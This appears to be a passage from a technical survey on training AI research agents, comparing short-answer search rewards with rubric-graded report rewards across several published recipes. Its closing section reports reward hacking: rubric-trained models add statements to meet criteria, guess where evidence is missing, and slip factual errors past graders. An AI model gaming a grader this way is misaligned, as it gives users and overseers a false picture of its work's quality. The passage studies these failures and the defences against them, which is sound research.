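GPT-5.2 scored 37.0 on the 59 requests where it completed the final edit properly. The original surveys scored 96.1. The models' text was mostly correct but left out most of what the checklists required.

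The gap between 37 and 96 exaggerates the difference in quality. The checklists come from the surveys, so the surveys were bound to score close to 100. A second expert writing on the same subject would make other choices and lose points for them. The summaries may also have dropped some details before the models began to write. But the models already had the papers, so poor web search can't explain the omissions. Writing in stages raised every model's score, which also suggests that the problem is how they select and organize material.

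In *Breaking the Long Horizon*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2026) tested whether training can improve only the writing. They gave every version of a model the same documents for each request in DeepResearch Bench. Their training rewarded each paragraph for following the outline, fitting the preceding text and addressing the request.

| Model | Before training | After training | Insight, before | Insight, after |
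|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 26.1 | 31.2 | 17.1 | 24.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 29.5 | 35.6 | 22.7 | 29.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | 35.9 | 38.8 | 29.5 | 33.2 |

The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, supplied the reward and graded the final reports, so part of the gain could come from learning what that model scores highly. But human annotators also preferred the trained models' reports. When they ranked three versions of each report from 1 (best) to 3, the trained model's version averaged 1.84 and the original model's 2.72.

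The gain for Qwen3-8B was 6.1 points. The short-answer agent WebExplorer-8B led the one-search version of the same model by only 3.4 points on this benchmark. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different documents, prompts and graders, but it does not suggest that search was the model's main limitation.

Qwen3-8B may have had some of the missing ability before training. When Xu and colleagues had the untrained model write eight reports and kept the one their judge preferred, its score rose to 34.8, nearly as high as after training. The model could write better reports but did not do so reliably. Qwen3-32B scored 35.9 with or without this procedure.

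The reply also assumes that the benefits of good search and good writing add together. Han and colleagues compared reasoning models with and without web search on the same requests, with responses scored from 1 to 10.

| Model | Fulfilling the request, without search | With search | Sound analysis, without search | With search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 5.03 | 4.22 | 5.32 | 4.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.08 | 4.57 | 5.70 | 5.14 |
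| GPT-5.2 | 5.54 | 5.50 | 6.21 | 6.05 |

With search, the models scored much higher for accurate and well-sourced information, but all three fulfilled the request less well and analyzed the subject less soundly. Han and colleagues suggest that a large amount of outside material can obscure the question and the structure of the argument. If so, an agent that learns to gather more material may need extra training to use it.

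The defenders have a better case for the most capable models. GPT-5.2 lost very little when it used search, although it was also the judge. Xu and colleagues' training also helped the larger Qwen model less than the smaller one. GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 are now about a year old, and their successors may have closed more of the gap. For models of 8 to 32 billion parameters, which many open research agents use, these experiments show that the writing can still improve considerably without any change to the search.

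## Recipes that combine short answers with report training

Developers who want an agent to write good reports usually still train it on some short-answer questions. OpenAI trained its research agent on both kinds of task, and the open recipes published since differ mainly in how they divide training between the two.

### One reward format for both

Xie and colleagues wanted QUEST to learn from fact-finding tasks and reports in the same reinforcement learning run, so they gave every task a rubric tree. The root holds the overall score. The branches split the request into narrower requirements until each leaf is a check a grader can make, such as whether a fact is correct or has a source. A tree for the question about Salinger's architect might have separate leaves for the author, the house, the architect and the supporting page. An agent that found the house but not the architect would get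 partial credit, whereas exact match would give it 0.

To make a fact-finding task, a program picks keywords that are popular on Google Trends. Claude Sonnet 4.5 browses the web for information about them, derives requirements that a grader can verify, and arranges these requirements in a tree before writing the question. GPT-5 turns the tree into a Python program that scores answers. Like the generators of obfuscated questions, this method works backwards from facts to a question. But the tree describes what a valid answer must satisfy instead of storing one answer, so a task can have several correct solutions.

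For reports, every tree starts with the same four branches, the qualities that DeepResearch Bench grades, such as readability and insight. Claude adds criteria for each request, sets their weights, and writes a reference report. A judge model scores the candidate and the reference side by side on each criterion. The program then converts the candidate's share of their combined grade into a rubric score, s.

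| Candidate's share of the combined grade | Rubric score s |
|---|---|
| 0.5 or more | 1 |
| 0.475 to 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.45 to 0.475 | 0.5 |
| 0.425 to 0.45 | 0.25 |
| Below 0.425 | 0 |

A candidate needs about 74% of the reference's grade to reach 0.425 and earn anything at all.

The full reward also depends on citations:

R = 0.75s + 0.25fs

where f is the share of citations that hold up. A program retrieves each cited page, and GPT-5-mini labels the citation as supported, unsupported or unknown. The unknown ones don't count. If s = 0.75 and f = 0.6, then R = 0.5625 + 0.1125 = 0.675. If s = 0, then R = 0 however good the citations are, so an agent can't make up for a failed task by citing well.

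The formula equals s(0.75 + 0.25f), so citations affect at most a quarter of the reward. A top-scoring report with no citations earns 0.75, as much as a report one level lower with perfect citations. Because f is a share of the citations given, a report whose only citation is sound earns as much as a report with the same s and thirty sound citations.

Fact-finding tasks outnumbered requests for reports by about three to one in this stage. Report scores still rose, but this doesn't show which part of the recipe was responsible. Some of the gain on DeepResearch Bench could come from training on its criteria, since the reward uses the same four headings.

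### Short answers first, reports later

Shao and colleagues fine-tuned DR Tulu on both short-answer and report examples, then used only report requests, about 9,000 of them, for reinforcement learning. Leaving the short-answer examples out of fine-tuning lowered short-answer accuracy but hardly affected reports, so their role in this recipe is to preserve the model's ability to answer short questions.

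For a request x and a report y, the rubric score is

S(x, y) = Σ w_k J(r_k, y) / Σ_{w_k > 0} w_k

where r_k is a criterion, w_k is its weight, and J is the judge's score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Criteria that describe faults have negative weights, and the denominator adds up only the positive ones. Suppose a rubric has two desirable features with weights 2 and 1, and a fault with weight −1. A report that fully shows the first feature, half shows the second and commits the fault scores (2 + 0.5 − 1) / 3 = 0.5.

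The rubrics change during training, because a list written in advance can't anticipate everything the agent will find or every bad habit it will pick up. The procedure has five steps:

1. Before training, a program searches the web for each request, and GPT-4.1 writes initial criteria from the results. These stay in use throughout.
2. At each training step, the agent writes several reports on the same request.
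3. GPT-4.1 reads the reports, the searches behind them and the existing criteria, then proposes new criteria. A positive one describes a strength or a piece of information that the rubric doesn't cover yet, and a negative one describes a fault.
4. GPT-4.1-mini scores every report on all the criteria, and GRPO updates the agent.
5. The program calculates how much the scores on each added criterion vary. It deletes any criterion on which all the reports scored the same and, up to a fixed number, keeps those with the largest standard deviations.

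The last step suits GRPO, which learns only from differences between attempts. But the step can also delete a criterion that every report fails, even if that criterion describes what the agent most needs to learn. GPT-4.1 then has to propose the criterion again once some reports begin to meet it.

In a small test, Shao and colleagues trained a model on a single request for a survey of retrieval-augmented generation, a technique in which a model writes from documents it has looked up. Some of its reports contained irrelevant Python code, a flaw that is hard to foresee when writing a rubric. The code became less common after new negative criteria penalized it.

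The changing criteria account for a fairly small part of DR Tulu's improvement. The whole reinforcement learning stage added almost 12 points, and average scores were up to 2 points lower without the changing criteria, although that gap was still widening as training went on.

A shorter experiment compared different kinds of fixed criteria over 500 steps:

| Criteria | ScholarQA-CS2 | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearch Bench |
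|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 73.4 | 37.5 | 68.6 | 39.4 |
| One general rubric for all requests | 80.6 | 36.0 | 65.0 | 37.5 |
| Written for each request, without searching | 83.2 | 34.8 | 66.6 | 37.6 |
| Written for each request from search results | 82.8 | 37.9 | 66.9 | 39.3 |

Criteria based on search results raised the average score the most, from 54.7 to 56.7. But the entire gain came from ScholarQA-CS2, where citations make up half the score, and the average for the other three benchmarks fell from 48.5 to 48.0. An early gain in the overall average can therefore come mostly from better citations. However, these runs were short and used only scientific requests, and DR Tulu's full run improved all four scores.

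*DEEPRUBRIC* (Zhu, Wei and colleagues, 2026) leaves out short answers altogether and fixes the criteria before training. A program takes a broad topic from Wikipedia or a collection of scientific papers, splits it into several levels of narrower questions, and attaches documents that help answer each one. A model then uses the narrowest questions to write both the request and its criteria, about seven per request. Starting from the questions is meant to ensure that the criteria cover what the request asks for.

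They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, which DR Tulu also started from, on examples for only 200 requests, then used 8,864 others for reinforcement learning. The resulting agent averaged 68.3 across ScholarQA-CS2, ResearchQA and DeepResearch Bench. By their count, the reinforcement learning took 750 processor-hours, compared with 9,700 for a DR Tulu checkpoint that averaged 68.2. The two teams used different processors, and searching a local collection instead of the live web probably also saved time. DR Tulu's final version took 27,000 processor-hours and averages 69.8 on the same benchmarks.

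An agent evidently doesn't need practice with short answers to do well on report benchmarks. But Zhu and colleagues evaluated their agent only on reports, so it's unclear whether it would also find an obscure fact.

### Separate graders for searching and writing

A developer can also keep the short-answer reward for search and use a rubric only for tasks with no reference answer. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes a general-purpose model that the Chinese company StepFun trained this way. For search tasks, a language model scores how well the answer matches the correct entity. For reports, a judge model receives the request, the rubric and the report.

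StepFun had already developed the report grader for a dedicated research agent, described in its *Step-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2025). At first, the judge could rate each criterion as fully satisfied (1), partially satisfied (0.5) or not satisfied (0). Strong judge models agreed less with one another and with human experts on the middle rating, so StepFun removed it from the reward. A partly met requirement now counts as unmet, and a partly present fault counts as present.

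One of StepFun's sample criteria for a financial report is whether it explains the risk associated with a fund's past returns. A report that mentions the risk without explaining it would get 0 under StepFun's rule but could get 0.5 under DR Tulu's. According to StepFun, the stricter rule gives clearer signals and speeds up training. However, an agent that goes from ignoring the risk to mentioning it earns nothing extra. This probably matters less when a report is graded on dozens of criteria than when a single answer is marked right or wrong.

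Step 3.5 Flash scored 69.0% on BrowseComp with a method for managing long searches, but this result can't show how well the two graders work together. StepFun used reinforcement learning to train separate expert models for different fields, then trained one model to imitate them all. Only about 20,000 of the 871,000 examples in the first round of fine-tuning were for search agents, and the rest covered mathematics, programming and many other subjects.

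### Separate writing stages and models

Step-DeepResearch starts learning to write reports before it practices complete research tasks. StepFun started from a base model with 32 billion parameters and collected financial research reports, surveys and other documents written by human experts. For each document, a language model wrote a request that could have led to it. Training on these pairs shows the base model how experts organize material, cite data and develop an argument, without requiring it to search.

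Fine-tuning then uses both questions with stored answers and open-ended research tasks. For the questions, StepFun kept only correct rollouts and preferred those with the fewest steps. When a stronger model got a question wrong, StepFun prompted it to reflect on the mistake and try again, up to three times. StepFun used the successful retries as examples of self-correction, with the prompts edited out. Without the stored answers, a program couldn't check which retries had worked. The final stage, reinforcement learning, uses reports and rubrics.

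The finished agent scored 61.4 on ResearchRubrics, a benchmark with expert-written criteria, close to the scores of OpenAI's and Google's research products. That score doesn't show how much the human reports helped. While training the model on its first 150 billion tokens of additional data, StepFun tracked progress with three short-answer tests, none of which measures writing. Accuracy rose by up to 10.9 points on FRAMES, whose questions require several facts, and by about 1 to 2 points on the two simpler tests.

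*Fathom-DeepResearch* (Singh, Singh and Moturi, 2025) splits searching and writing between two models, each built from Qwen3-4B. The search model learned through reinforcement learning alone, starting with about 5,000 synthesized questions. The developers kept a question only if two models with search tools both gave the stored answer and a third model without search failed.

In the second stage of training, the reward depended on tool use as well as on the answer and its format. GPT-4.1 labeled each tool call as new or redundant. A correct rollout lost up to half its reward for redundant calls, while a wrong one could receive up to 0.4 for searches and pages that added something new. Compared with rewarding only the answer and format, this raised accuracy from 58.2% to 64.8% on FRAMES and from 43.2% to 50.0% on WebWalkerQA. It also increased the average length from 5,500 to 14,500 tokens.

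The second model receives the first model's search record and does no searching itself. It plans the sections, which sources each will use, and how to draw conclusions from the evidence. Then it writes the report, citing only pages from that record. It learned to do this by imitating GPT-5's plans and reports for 2,500 questions.

Together, the two models scored 45.5 on DeepResearch Bench, about the same as DR Tulu's 45.4, although the developers never used a reward for reports. This is good evidence that a searcher trained on short answers can support a decent report if another model does the writing. It is unclear how much the search training contributed, because Singh and colleagues compared their training methods only on short-answer tests. The writing model may account for most of the score, since it learned from a much stronger model.

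Its citations are weaker. The benchmark's checker found that 56.1% of them supported the claims they were attached to, compared with 78.0% for OpenAI's Deep Research and 90.2% for Perplexity's. Restricting a writer to pages in the search record prevents invented URLs, but it doesn't ensure a page supports the sentence that cites it.

Meituan's *LongCat-DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026) divides the work among many agents. Three planners look briefly at sources and propose outlines. Other agents merge the proposals, look for gaps and revise the plan. A separate researcher then investigates and writes each section. One editor reads the whole draft and decides what needs to change, and other agents revise individual sections.

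One request was for a review of methods for managing investment portfolios. The merged plan had 19 subsections but left out "Deep Portfolio Theory", an approach that uses neural networks. One agent noticed the omission when checking the plan, and another added the topic before the research began. Later, two sections turned out to discuss the same findings about stock returns, so the editor assigned the full discussion to one and had the other refer to it. The finished report still contained the internal label "S1.5", which readers couldn't match to a section because the heading it pointed to didn't show the number.

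Meituan, a Chinese technology company, also tested how much of the improvement came from this arrangement and how much from a newer model. The criteria in DeepResearch Bench II, one of the benchmarks in the table, come from articles by experts.

| Model and method | DeepResearch Bench | DeepResearch Bench II | ResearchRubrics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous model, one agent | 47.7 | 33.1 | 60.3 | 47.0 |
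| Previous model, divided work | 53.6 | 48.7 | 71.9 | 58.1 |
| Newer model, divided work | 55.3 | 51.4 | 79.8 | 62.1 |

Dividing the work among many agents raised the average by 11 points without further training, and the newer model added another 4. Running that many agents almost certainly takes more computation than running one, which could explain part of the 11-point gain. In a smaller test, simplifying the planning lowered the score by 4.4 points, having a single agent research the whole report lowered it by 1.8, and leaving out the editors lowered it by 0.6. Obfuscated questions give an agent little practice in this kind of planning.

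The results provide little evidence about how best to train the model itself. Meituan recorded examples of planning, research and editing, then trained its general-purpose models on a mix of these and other data. It cautions that the scores don't isolate the effect of any one data source or training stage, and the role of short answers in the mix is equally unclear.

### The cost of grading reports

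All the recipes that use rubrics in reinforcement learning give up the fast grading that makes short answers attractive. QUEST's evaluations take four minutes on average, so scoring eight attempts at each of 5,000 tasks (40,000 scores) would take about 2,700 hours if done one at a time. Xie and colleagues ran many evaluations in parallel and let training continue with whichever scores had arrived. When rubric trees are used for every task, fact-finding tasks also lose the benefit of a simple comparison.

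Report training can use cheaper judges. StepFun found that scoring a report on every criterion could take dozens of calls to a large model, so it trained its own judge to reproduce a stronger model's scores and explanations. Shao and colleagues replaced the two GPT models that wrote criteria and judged reports with Qwen3-8B. After 1,000 steps, DR Tulu's average had risen by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 with the GPT models.

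The scores also have to distinguish one report from another, and Xie and colleagues tried three schemes before they managed this. In the first, the judge marked each criterion as not satisfied, partially satisfied or satisfied, without a reference report, and about half the reports scored close to 1. In the second, the judge decided only whether each report won, tied or lost against one by a stronger model, and nearly every report lost. Both schemes work poorly with GRPO because they give too many attempts the same reward. The final scheme still compares each report with a reference, but it also records how far behind a losing report is.

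Training with a rubric can make an agent worse even when the judge applies the rubric correctly. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses strong judges to compare a model before and after such training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't. The survey also reports that, on seven-point scales, completeness rose by 1.07, while conciseness fell by 2.91 and factual correctness by 0.85.

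This is likely because 90.2% of the rubric's weight was on criteria that a response could meet by including a particular statement. A model that adds more statements will meet more of these criteria, even if some of the additions are wrong or irrelevant. Exact match, by contrast, is biased against additions.

Rubrics can also favor guessing. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests automatically written rubrics on requests that the supplied evidence can't answer. In one case, the sources reported no trials on preventing an infection and gave no probability that a treatment would prevent it. An unsupported inference still scored higher on the rubric than an answer that stuck to the evidence. Replacing a right-or-wrong reward with a rubric therefore doesn't necessarily teach an agent to admit what it couldn't find.

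Rubrics can also miss factual errors. Zhu and colleagues replaced three to five facts with plausible errors in each report on 750 requests. Rubrics written from the request and search results did not score the original above the altered version in 13.2% of cases. The team's own rubrics, which they built from the evidence first, failed in 6.1%.

Developers are trying several ways to make rubrics harder to exploit. DR Tulu's negative criteria penalize a fault once it has appeared. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes such methods as reactive, and instead simulates attempts to exploit a rubric before training and repairs the weaknesses they expose. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) takes the simpler precaution of leaving out randomly chosen criteria at every training step. All attempts at the same request are scored with the same reduced rubric, so their scores remain comparable, but the agent can't count on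 one template to satisfy whichever criteria remain.
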